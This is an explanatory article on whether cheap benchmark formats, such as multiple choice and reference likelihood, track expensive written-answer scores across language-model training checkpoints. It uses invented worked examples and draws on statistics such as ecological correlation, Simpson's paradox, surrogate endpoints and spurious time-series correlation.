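# Do cheap and expensive benchmark formats agree over the course of language model training?

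## Checkpoints, benchmarks and answer formats

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its developers test it repeatedly during training to track its progress. Each test uses a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The same question can be asked in several formats. In the most expensive format, the model writes out an answer. In cheaper formats, the model picks an answer from a list, or the developers measure the probability it gives the correct answer. Developers who rely on a cheap format assume that its scores rise and fall with those of the expensive format during training.

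Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes text from web pages, academic papers and code. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, assembled 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. It learns to do so in post-training, a later stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The training software saves a copy of the weights at intervals. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and developers can load and test it like a finished model.

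### Why developers test checkpoints

Developers get the training loss, a running measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, at every training step without running a separate evaluation. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the open model SmolLM3, explains why this loss can be misleading. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the text is easier to predict, but does not necessarily give a more capable model. Losses also stop being comparable when developers change how text is split into tokens.

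Benchmarks can reveal that a training run is failing. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), SmolLM3 was falling short of expectations after 1 trillion of an eventual 11 trillion tokens. The cause was a bug in the code that split the model over several processors, and the team restarted the run. Developers also use benchmarks to compare training recipes. They train small models, or larger ones briefly, that differ in one ingredient, such as the data mix, and keep the ingredient that scores best. Hugging Face ran more than 100 such trials for SmolLM3. The trials and debugging took 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

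Some tests help developers choose between two checkpoints. Hugging Face compared a checkpoint trained on passages of up to 32,000 tokens with one trained further on passages of up to 64,000, and found that the second did better on passages of 128,000. Other tests show when a model gains an ability. In *OLMES*, a standard for running benchmarks, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked the model OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When the model had to answer with a letter, it did no better than guessing until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens.

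Testing checkpoints takes time. In one post-training stage of Olmo 3, the developers trained for 36 hours and then spent about 12 more evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. Benchmarks with written answers are slower, and developers usually run them rarely during training, according to *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training*, a summary from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS.

### One question in four formats

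In every format, the model takes a sequence of tokens and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Gu and colleagues use the example of a grade-school science question about which material makes up most of Earth's core. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the right answer is iron. The probabilities that follow are invented.

In the generative format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model writes its answer token by token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs differ. Exact match then scores the answer 1 if it agrees with the reference and 0 if it does not. If the reference is "iron", the answer "mostly iron, with some nickel" scores 0, although it is a better answer. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language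 Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) regard this as the central difficulty of the field, because one idea can be worded in many ways and the best automatic judges of whether two wordings mean the same are language models. For mathematics problems, scorers commonly compare only the final number.

If the answer is a program, the software runs it against a set of tests. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes them all, averaged over problems, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. To estimate it, developers draw n samples per problem, count the c that pass, and compute

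pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 samples of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently comes out too low.

In multiple choice by label, the prompt lists the options with the letters A to D. The model's answer is the letter with the highest probability as the next token. If the probabilities are 0.20 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.05 for D, the model answers B, which stands for iron, the correct option. The benchmark score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

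Multiple choice by completion, which many papers call cloze, leaves the options out of the prompt. The software appends each option to the question separately and adds up the log probabilities of the option's tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so developers often apply length normalisation, dividing the total by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes.

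| Option | Probability | Natural log | Log divided by characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | 0.02 | −3.91 | −0.65 |
| iron | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.58 |
| magma | 0.08 | −2.53 | −0.51 |
| quartz | 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.77 |

The model picks "iron" without normalisation and "magma" with it. Normalisation removes a bias towards short options, but in this case the short option was correct. It usually helps over a whole benchmark. On ARC-Easy, the source of the question, Gu and colleagues found that dividing by the number of characters gave the best accuracy for 13 of 15 models. No form of normalisation fixes an option like "none of the above", which makes no sense unless the prompt lists the other options. A hybrid format avoids this problem by listing the options in the prompt and still scoring their full text.

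*Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares label and completion formats on 22 models and calls the label format symbol-based. Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and reporting the better score, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) still does so for part of its tests. This is reasonable for a finished model, but over a training run it combines two different measurements in one curve, which may change format halfway.

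Accuracy also discards much of what the model computed, because it changes only when the right option overtakes the others. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, therefore also record the right option's probability as a share of the total for all options. In the example, this share is 0.10 out of 0.21, or 0.48.

Reference likelihood scores only the correct answer and uses no wrong options. The score is the probability the model gives "iron" after the question, which is 0.10 here. Developers usually report it as bits-per-byte, where lower is better. −log₂(0.10) is 3.32 bits, and dividing by the 4 bytes in "iron" gives 0.83. If a later checkpoint gives "iron" a probability of 0.20, bits-per-byte falls to 0.58. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable between models that split text differently. Software that uses natural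 logarithms must also divide by ln 2, as the formula in *TokEval* (2026) does. Bits-per-byte would fall by the same amount even if "magma" had become more probable than "iron".

### Chance level, floor and ceiling

Random guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, 50% of yes-or-no questions, and practically no written answers. This is called the chance level. *OPEN-1B* reports that OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion parameters, scored 26.9% on MMLU by label after training on 4 trillion tokens. One common rescaling subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by the difference between 100% and the chance level, so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%. On this scale, the model's 26.9% becomes 2.5%.

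A benchmark is at its floor when checkpoint after checkpoint scores zero or chance, no matter how much the model is learning. Pass@1 is hard to interpret early in training for a similar reason, since each attempt either passes or fails, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026) adds a smoother measure alongside it. In *How2Everything* (2026), OLMo 2 1B's score on a benchmark of written how-to instructions rose only from 0.06 to 1.59 over pretraining, then reached 6.39 after midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data. Benchmarks also have a ceiling, often below 100%. *Olmo 3* notes that scores on some benchmarks level off when the remaining error is close to the rate of labelling errors. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%.

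### What each format costs

A forward pass is one run of a token sequence through the model. Biderman and colleagues explain that one pass is enough to score a known answer, because the model predicts the next token at every position of its input at once. A pass over the question and answer together gives the probability of each answer token, so reference likelihood takes one pass per question. Completion takes up to K passes for K options, but can need fewer because the pass for one option also gives the probability of any other option that is a single token. Letters are single tokens, so the label format needs only one pass.

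A written answer takes one pass per token, since the model needs each token before it can compute the next. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) converts written-answer benchmarks into formats that need fewer passes. It gives the number of passes per question as 1 for reference likelihood, K for completion with K options, and T for a written answer, where T is the number of generated tokens and is much larger than K. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 questions. If each solution runs to 100 tokens, the written format needs 131,900 passes, completion with four options needs 5,276, and reference likelihood needs 1,319.

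Generating a short answer can take fewer passes than scoring the options. "Iron" and an end-of-answer token take two passes, while four options might take more. If a benchmark requires one fixed string under greedy decoding, a single pass can check whether each token of that string is the model's most likely token, unless the model must reason before answering. The compute needed to generate answers can also change during training. In *How2Everything*, the 1B model wrote 248 tokens per answer at the first checkpoint tested and 82 at the end of pretraining.

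Counting passes gives only a rough idea of running time, because a pass over a long prompt involves far more arithmetic than a pass that adds one token. The chip processes a prompt in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how, during generation, the chip loads the model's weights from memory for each new token and uses them once, leaving much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

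The software also keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens it has already processed (*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, 2026). *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) discusses reusing these results for repeated text, which can avoid processing the same question K times for K answer options. For long outputs, generating tokens one by one still often takes up most of the total time, according to *SweetSpot* (2026). The running times that Hangya and colleagues measured also do not follow the pass counts closely.

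### Three correlation coefficients

Suppose four successive checkpoints score 30, 40, 50 and 60 in a cheap format and 1, 2, 4 and 17 in an expensive one. Researchers commonly use three coefficients to measure how well the two series agree, all of which range from −1 to 1.

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For each checkpoint, we subtract each format's average from its score and multiply the two differences. We then add up these products and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Here that is 250 / √(500 × 166), or 0.87. Both scores rise at every step, but the jump from 4 to 17 moves the points away from a straight line. If one format stays at its floor throughout, the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined.

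Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the ranks of the scores. The ranks are the same in both formats, so the Spearman correlation is exactly 1.

Kendall correlation is the share of checkpoint pairs that both formats put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For these six pairs it is again 1. If the first two expensive scores are swapped, giving 2, 1, 4 and 17, Pearson falls only to 0.83, Spearman to 0.80 and Kendall to 0.67. Five of the six pairs now agree, and this share is the decision accuracy. Without ties, Kendall is twice the decision accuracy minus one, and *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the two as the same measure on different scales.

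The sign of bits-per-byte has to be flipped before computing the correlation, or good agreement will appear as a negative coefficient. A negative coefficient can also reflect real disagreement. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models with two setups and found a Kendall correlation of −0.6 between the final rankings, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs changed order. One setup used the completion format and measured accuracy, while the other used answer labels and measured the probability of the right answer. The setups also differed in normalisation and in how they combined tasks, so the format alone may not explain the reversal.

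The four invented checkpoints come from a single training run, whereas each of the six Norwegian models comes from its own. A developer who sees the score on the cheap format rise from 50 to 60 needs to know whether the score on the expensive format has risen too and, if so, whether the same would be true of another model.

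## Correlation within one model and correlation across models

Developers use a cheap format to monitor a single training run and to compare models. For monitoring, the cheap and expensive scores must rise and fall together over the run's checkpoints. For comparison, the two formats must rank different models in the same order. A cheap format can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

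### How to calculate each measure

Suppose developers have scored several checkpoints of each of M models in both formats. Let xₘₜ be model m's score in the cheap format at checkpoint t, and yₘₜ its score in the expensive format. Model m's averages over its checkpoints are x̄ₘ and ȳₘ, and the averages over all checkpoints of all models are x̄ and ȳ.

The within-model correlation is the Pearson correlation over the checkpoints of one run:

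rₘ = Σₜ (xₘₜ − x̄ₘ)(yₘₜ − ȳₘ) / √[Σₜ (xₘₜ − x̄ₘ)² × Σₜ (yₘₜ − ȳₘ)²]

Within-model correlation is the measure that matters for monitoring. Its average over M models is (r₁ + … + r_M) / M, which Hangya and colleagues call the macro-averaged correlation. This average indicates how well the cheap format tracks a typical run, but it can hide large differences between models. For example, correlations of 1, 1 and −0.5 average 0.5, although the cheap format would mislead anyone monitoring the third model.

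The pooled correlation applies the same formula to all checkpoints of all models at once, with deviations from x̄ and ȳ. It is relevant to guessing an expensive score from a cheap one without knowing which model produced it. Hangya and colleagues call this the micro-averaged correlation and group it with the measures for monitoring a single model. This grouping is questionable because the correlation also depends on how the models differ from one another.

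The across-model correlation uses one score per model and format. Researchers often calculate it on ranks, as a Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σₘ dₘ² / [M(M² − 1)],

where dₘ is the difference between the model's ranks in the two formats. It is the relevant measure for a developer who wants to rank models without running the expensive test. The single score can come from the last checkpoint or from an average over checkpoints. Hangya and colleagues averaged over all the checkpoints they tested, although some of their models had trained on far more tokens than others. Longer training can raise a model's average in both formats, so part of the agreement may reflect the length of training.

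Decision accuracy counts pairs instead of measuring distances. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, introduced it to test whether small models reveal which pretraining data will produce the better large model. For a set P of pairs (i, j), it is

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) Σ 1[sign(xᵢ − xⱼ) = sign(yᵢ − yⱼ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if both differences have the same sign and 0 if not. In *DataDecide*, x is the score of a small model and y that of a large one, but the formula works equally well for a cheap and an expensive format. It gives the probability that the cheap measurement picks the right winner from a randomly chosen pair. The pairs can be checkpoints, models or training recipes, and the result can be completely different for each.

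### Three models with opposite answers

Take three invented models with four checkpoints each.

| Model | Cheap scores | Average | Expensive scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 45, 50, 55 | 47.5 | 10, 14, 18, 22 | 16 |
| B | 50, 55, 60, 65 | 57.5 | 5, 9, 13, 17 | 11 |
| C | 60, 65, 70, 75 | 67.5 | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 6 |

In every run, each new checkpoint gains 5 points in the cheap format and 4 in the expensive one. Each model's checkpoints therefore lie on a rising straight line, so all three within-model correlations are 1. But Model C is the best of the three in the cheap format and the worst in the expensive one. The rank differences are 2, 0 and −2, so the across-model rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 8 / (3 × 8) = −1. Decision accuracy is 1 for the 18 pairs of checkpoints from the same run and 0 for the three pairs of models.

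The pooled correlation over all 12 checkpoints is about −0.14. To see where this number comes from, split each checkpoint's distance from the overall average into two steps:

xₘₜ − x̄ = (xₘₜ − x̄ₘ) + (x̄ₘ − x̄).

The first bracket is the difference between the checkpoint's score and its own model's average, and the second is the difference between that average and the overall average. The expensive scores split in the same way. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all checkpoints gives four sums. Two of them are zero because each model's deviations from its own average sum to zero. The other two are the within-model part and the between-model part.

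Model A's cheap scores deviate from the model's average by −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and its expensive scores by −6, −2, 2 and 6. The products are 45, 5, 5 and 45, which add up to 100. Models B and C have the same deviations, so the within part is 300. The three models' averages differ from the overall average by −10, 0 and 10 points on the cheap format, and by 5, 0 and −5 points on the expensive format. The products are −50, 0 and −50. Each counts four times, once per checkpoint, so the between part is −400. The sums of squares split into within and between parts in the same way.

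| | Cross-products | Squares, cheap | Squares, expensive | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within models | 300 | 375 | 240 | 1 |
| Between models | −400 | 800 | 200 | −1 |
| All checkpoints | −100 | 1,175 | 440 | −0.14 |

The last column applies the Pearson formula to each row. The pooled value therefore combines perfect agreement within models with perfect disagreement across them, and describes neither. It also changes with the choice of models, even when every within-model correlation remains 1. If the expensive scores of models A and C were swapped, the between part would be +400 and the pooled correlation 0.97. If all three models had the expensive scores of model B, the between part would be zero and the pooled correlation 0.56.

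### From census districts to repeated measurements

Sociologists also faced this problem, because they often used figures for districts, such as the percentage of residents who could not read, to draw conclusions about individuals. In 1950, Robinson compared the two kinds of correlation in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, using data from the 1930 United States census. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, but 0.946 between the percentages for the nine census divisions. Between the percentages for the 48 states it was 0.773, so the result also depended on how the country was divided.

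The correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate even changed sign. Among individuals it was 0.118, as about 9.9% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. But places with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy, and the correlation was −0.619 across the nine divisions and −0.526 across the states.

Robinson linked the correlations in one equation. If f is the share of the cheap scores' sum of squares that lies between groups, and g the same share for the expensive scores, the equation can be rearranged as

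pooled = √(f × g) × between + √[(1 − f)(1 − g)] × within.

In the three-model example, f is 800/1,175, or 0.68, and g is 200/440, or 0.45. The pooled correlation is 0.56 × (−1) + 0.42 × 1, which is again −0.14. The three correlations are equal only in special cases. Robinson concluded that researchers could not substitute a correlation between districts for one between individuals.

A single training run can take a model from chance level to its final score, so checkpoints of one model may differ more than finished models do. The correlation within a model can then easily be higher than the correlation between models. Robinson argued that correlations between groups are normally higher than those between individuals, but his argument does not carry over to training runs because it relies on members of a group being more alike than the whole population, as people within a district are compared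 with people in the country as a whole.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern holds within every group but reverses in the combined data. It is named after Edward Simpson, who analysed such reversals in 1951. The three-model example is a case of it, because the correlation is 1 within each run but negative overall. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) uses the term more broadly, for any conflict between patterns at different levels of analysis. Its plots of invented data show that the same pooled trend can occur when the correlation within individuals is perfectly positive, perfectly negative, or zero.

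Medical researchers face the problem when they measure each patient several times. In *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, Bland and Altman (1995) distinguish two questions. The first is whether patients with a high average on one measurement also have a high average on the other, which researchers can answer by correlating the patients' averages. The second is whether one measurement changes when the other changes in the same patient, which requires first removing the differences between patients. Their example uses 47 pairs of pH and carbon dioxide readings from eight patients. Treating all 47 pairs as independent gave a correlation of −0.07, which looks like no relationship, but the correlation within patients was −0.51.

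To obtain the second figure, Bland and Altman fitted a line through each patient's data. The lines could start at different heights but had to have the same slope. Bakdash and Marusich call the result the repeated-measures correlation and provide software for it. Its size is

√[SS(measure) / (SS(measure) + SS(error))].

SS(measure) is the variation that the common slope explains after removing the differences between individuals, and SS(error) is the variation left around the lines. The coefficient takes the sign of the slope. For checkpoints, it equals the sum of the within-model cross-products divided by the square root of the product of the two formats' within-model sums of squares, each added up over all models. In the three-model example, that is 300 / √(375 × 240), or 1. In an invented data set of ten people with five measurements each, Bakdash and Marusich obtained a coefficient of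 0.96, while the correlation between the ten people's averages was 0.13.

The repeated-measures correlation differs from the average within-model correlation, which gives every model equal weight and lets each have its own slope. The repeated-measures correlation gives more weight to models whose scores vary more, and it falls when the slopes differ. If we divide model C's expensive scores by 4, to get 0, 1, 2 and 3, each within-model correlation is still 1, but the repeated-measures correlation drops to 0.90. Adding a constant to one model's scores leaves the coefficient unchanged, but multiplying or dividing them can change it, although Bakdash and Marusich write that linear transformations of one individual's data do not. The difference matters to developers who want to predict a gain in the expensive format from a gain in the cheap one, because they need a slope that holds for more than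 one model. A low coefficient can also mean that the scores hardly changed during training, so it helps to plot each run before interpreting the coefficient.

### Why neither kind of correlation implies the other

The cheap format can follow the expensive one closely in every run and still pick the wrong model, as the three-model example shows. The expensive score is 0.8 times the cheap score minus 22 for model A, minus 35 for model B and minus 48 for model C. These constants do not affect the correlation within a model, but they do affect comparisons between models. Model C leads model B by 10 points on the cheap format, which would be worth 8 points on the expensive format if both models had the same constant. Because 13 more points are subtracted for model C, it scores 5 points lower than model B. The cheap format picks the wrong model at every checkpoint, and testing more checkpoints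 of the same runs would not help.

Hangya and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in real data. They compared SQuAD, a reading test that requires written answers, with BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark. The correlation within each model averaged 0.79, but the rank correlation across models was −0.30.

The opposite inference is that developers can use a cheap format to monitor a run if it ranks models correctly. Suppose three other models have these scores.

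| Model | Cheap scores | Expensive scores |
|---|---|---|
| D | 40, 41, 42, 43 | 13, 12, 11, 10 |
| E | 60, 61, 62, 63 | 23, 22, 21, 20 |
| F | 80, 81, 82, 83 | 33, 32, 31, 30 |

Both formats rank F above E and E above D, so the across-model rank correlation is 1. Within every run, however, the cheap score rises while the expensive score falls, and each within-model correlation is −1. A developer watching only the cheap format would see steady progress and continue training a model that was getting worse. The pooled correlation of 0.98 does not reflect this disagreement within runs, because differences between models account for almost all of the variation. Neighbouring models are 20 points apart in the cheap format, whereas scores within each run span only 3 points.

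Mild versions of this problem are probably more common than a complete reversal. Almost any sensible test will correctly rank models that range from very weak to very strong. Changes of one or two points late in a run are much harder to detect, so a high correlation across models of such different strength is little evidence that a cheap format can detect them.

In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates how much a user can lose by relying on a pooled correlation. The main application is robotics, where engineers test control programs in a simulator before trying them on real robots. In one example with three programs and three tasks, two simulators both have a correlation of 0.954 with the real success rates, but one ranks the best program first on two tasks and the other on none. A simulator can have a high pooled correlation mainly because it separates easy tasks from hard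 ones, just as a cheap benchmark format can have one mainly because it separates strong models from weak ones.

Viola's bounds apply to any table of groups and candidates, including models and their checkpoints. With K candidates in each group, a pooled correlation r guarantees nothing about the choice within groups unless 1 − r² is less than roughly 2.92/K. If each model has 15 or more checkpoints, a pooled correlation of 0.9 does not rule out that the cheap format picks the worst checkpoint for every model. Real formats will usually do much better than this worst case, but the correlation alone is not enough, so researchers should also publish the scores behind it.

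Suppose the two scores are plotted against each other and the checkpoints of all models lie close to one rising line. The cheap format then works for both monitoring and comparison, as long as the distances from the line are small compared with the differences developers want to detect. Giving each model its own colour in the plot shows whether the runs follow the same line or parallel ones.

### When developers change the recipe

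Developers who compare training recipes want to know whether a change that improves a model's score on the cheap format also improves its score on the expensive one. An ordinary correlation across models is not enough to show this, because the models in such studies usually differ in size, data and length of training at once.

Suppose developers train a small and a large model on each of two recipes, P and Q.

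| Model | Cheap | Expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Small, recipe P | 40 | 10 |
| Small, recipe Q | 42 | 8 |
| Large, recipe P | 70 | 40 |
| Large, recipe Q | 72 | 38 |

The Pearson correlation across the four models is 0.99 because the large models score higher on both formats. But recipe Q raises the cheap score and lowers the expensive one at both sizes, so a developer who relied on the cheap format would choose the wrong recipe. Decision accuracy is 67% over all six pairs and 0% over the two pairs that differ only in recipe.

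Medical statisticians know this as the problem of surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as whether a tumour has disappeared, that stands in for the outcome doctors care about, such as survival. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, which requires that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The main criterion for this, now called the Prentice criterion, is that patients with the same surrogate result have the same distribution of true outcomes whichever treatment they received.

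For training runs, the treatment is the recipe, and the criterion requires that checkpoints with the same cheap score have the same expensive score on average, whatever the recipe. If A, B and C are models of the same size trained on three different recipes, they clearly fail this criterion. At a cheap score of 55, model A has an expensive score of 22 and model B has 9. At a cheap score of 65, model B has 17 and model C has 4. The criterion is hard to check in practice, and Molenberghs (2002) notes that it matches Prentice's definition exactly only for binary outcomes.

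Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show that one measure can be an unreliable substitute for another even if the two correlate perfectly within each treatment group. In their example, the two measures follow a straight line through zero in each group, but the line is steeper for the new treatment. To use invented benchmark scores, suppose the expensive score is 0.2 times the cheap score under the old training recipe and 0.4 times under the new one. If the new recipe lowers the average cheap score from 60 to 50, the average expensive score rises from 12 to 20. The cheap format would wrongly suggest a decline, even though the within-model correlation is 1 under both recipes.

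A within-model correlation describes what happens as a model trains on a fixed recipe, but a new recipe can change the relationship. For example, adding multiple-choice exercises to the training data might raise multiple-choice scores without improving the model's written answers. Baker and Kramer point out that researchers could still draw the correct inference if they could predict the new relationship accurately from earlier studies. They consider this rare in medicine, since each new treatment may produce a different relationship.

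*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a real example from an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials, in which 11,955 patients received drugs before surgery. Patients whose tumours disappeared after the drugs had less than half the risk of a relapse or similar event (hazard ratio 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these events. Doctors could use tumour disappearance to judge a patient's prospects, but not to find out which treatment was better.

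A treatment can even improve a surrogate while harming the patient. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a heart drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which doctors associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can fail in this way, and each has a counterpart in training. First, a treatment may affect survival without going through the surrogate, as a recipe may improve written answers without improving multiple choice. Second, another factor may influence both measurements, such as the stage of the disease in patients or the number of tokens the model has seen in a training run. Third, doctors may change the treatment when they see a poor surrogate result. Developers do something similar when they adjust the data mix because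 a cheap score is lagging, and the relationship they observed earlier may then no longer hold.

Medical researchers address this by collecting many trials, estimating each treatment's effect on both endpoints, and checking whether one effect predicts the other. For some surrogates it does. In eight trials of a treatment for another group of breast cancer patients, the effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. But such results can become outdated. For one surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer, the figure was 98% in an analysis of ten trials and 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials from a period with more treatment options. Similarly, a cheap format that worked for comparing one year's data mixes may fail for comparing the next year's training methods.

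Even the correlation between effects can mislead. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a simulation study of cancer screening, found that this correlation can be well below 1 for a valid surrogate and statistically significant for an invalid one. An evaluation of a surrogate should therefore also include decision accuracy, which is how often the surrogate would have led to the right decision.

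For language models, the equivalent of many trials is a set of training runs that differ only in the recipe. Magnusson and colleagues built such a set by training 1,050 models, using 25 pretraining data recipes, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. They ranked the recipes by the average score of each recipe's three billion-parameter models, and found that ranking them with 150-million-parameter models gave the same order for about 80% of the 300 pairs of recipes. This tests whether small models can substitute for large ones, but not whether multiple choice can replace written answers, because the target was accuracy in multiple choice by completion. Testing that would require scoring the same models in both formats.

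Decision accuracy counts every pair equally, so it can be high even when a cheap format makes a serious mistake. Suppose the format ranks the worst of 25 recipes first and puts the other 24 in the correct order. It gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, for a decision accuracy of 92%, but a developer who picked the top recipe would get the worst one. The Spearman correlation is lower, at 0.77, because it penalises large errors in rank more heavily, as Heineman and colleagues note. Developers who only want the best recipe should also check how much worse the recipe the cheap format ranks first is than the true winner. Viola calls this difference "regret" and recommends publishing it along with the scores.

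Many recipes also differ by less than runs of the same recipe with different seeds do. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between seeds could reach 2 percentage points for some recipes on most tasks. If a new recipe scores one point higher in the cheap format and one point lower in the expensive format, a single run of each recipe cannot show whether the formats disagree or the seeds caused the difference.

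## How shared trends and checkpoint noise distort a correlation

The within-model correlation is the right measure for monitoring a run, but it can mislead. Most benchmark scores rise during training, and two rising scores correlate strongly even if they have nothing else in common. Random variation between checkpoints usually lowers the correlation and makes formats that agree appear unrelated. Most measured correlations contain both errors, in proportions that depend on which checkpoints the researchers tested.

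### Two scores that rise together

Take an invented run with six checkpoints, each trained on twice as many tokens as the one before.

| Billion tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score | 30 | 36 | 38 | 44 | 46 | 52 |
| Change | | +6 | +2 | +6 | +2 | +6 |
| Expensive score | 5 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| Change | | +2 | +6 | +2 | +6 | +2 |

The Pearson correlation between the scores is 274 / √(310 × 262), or 0.96. Both scores rise at every checkpoint, so the Spearman and Kendall correlations are exactly 1. But whenever the cheap score rises a lot, the expensive score rises only a little, and the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next is −1.

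The correlation of 0.96 is correct, but it shows only that both formats score late checkpoints above early ones, which the developer could have guessed without running either test. The logarithm of the token count correlates with the expensive score at 0.99, so it predicts that score better than the cheap format does. A developer who used the cheap format to judge whether the last stretch of training helped more than the one before would be wrong every time.

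Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, examined high correlations between series with no apparent connection. According to *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016), Yule rejected attempts to invent a real link to explain these correlations, and suspected that they arise because the values in a time series are not independent random draws.

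The effect can occur without an upward trend. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a new random step, so the series has no built-in direction but tends to drift away from its starting point. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks with 50 values each. A standard test at the 5% level found a relationship in roughly three-quarters of the pairs, when it should have found one in about 5%.

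Using longer series or rank correlations does not solve this problem. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves that the Spearman and Kendall correlations between two such walks remain widely spread around zero as the walks get longer, with standard deviations approaching 0.47 and 0.33. With 2,000 observations, the usual test treats a Spearman correlation of 0.044 as significant, so it will almost always find a relationship between walks that are unrelated. Shuffling one series to see what correlation chance would produce also fails, because it destroys the drift that causes the problem. A p-value for a correlation between two training curves is therefore very weak evidence unless the test accounts for the order of the checkpoints.

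### Removing the trend

The simplest remedy is differencing, which means correlating the changes between checkpoints instead of the scores. In a second set of simulations, Granger and Newbold found a false relationship between two random walks 76% of the time when they used the values and 8% of the time when they used the changes. They also cite a study whose equation appeared to explain 99% of the variation in British consumption from 1947 to 1962, but practically none of the variation in its yearly changes.

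Differencing removes most of the signal and adds noise. Suppose scores rise by an average of 1 point per checkpoint over 20 checkpoints, and each measured score is the true score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The true scores then have a variance of about 33 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the noise hardly affects the correlation between scores. The change between two neighbouring checkpoints includes the noise of both, which raises the noise variance to 2. If the true gains vary from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.5, their variance is 0.25. The changes in two formats with this much noise would have a correlation of 0.25 / 2.25, or 0.11, even if the true gains agreed perfectly.

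A low correlation between changes can therefore mean that the formats disagree or that the checkpoints are too close together. Comparing checkpoints five steps apart helps, but it leaves the developer with fewer separate changes to work with. If the true gains vary independently, the variance of the true change rises to 1.25 while the noise variance stays at 2, and the expected correlation increases to 0.38.

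Granger and Newbold also simulated random walks with independent noise added to every value, which resemble benchmark scores more closely. Testing the changes between consecutive values then produced false relationships about twice as often as it should have, because neighbouring changes share the noise in the value between them. They did not think differencing would work in every case, so they suggested analysing both the values and the changes and interpreting the results together. This is also sensible for checkpoints.

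A second remedy is to estimate the trend and subtract it. Scores often rise quickly at first and more slowly later, so a straight line usually fits them better against the logarithm of the token count than against the token count itself. In the example, the fitted line rises by 4.17 points per doubling for the cheap format and by 3.83 for the expensive one. The cheap scores lie −0.57, 1.26, −0.91, 0.91, −1.26 and 0.57 points from their line. The expensive scores have the same deviations with the opposite signs, so the correlation is again −1. Statisticians call this the partial correlation, and it can also be calculated directly from the three ordinary correlations:

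partial correlation = (r_ce − r_ct × r_et) / √[(1 − r_ct²)(1 − r_et²)],

where c is the cheap score, e the expensive score and t the log token count.

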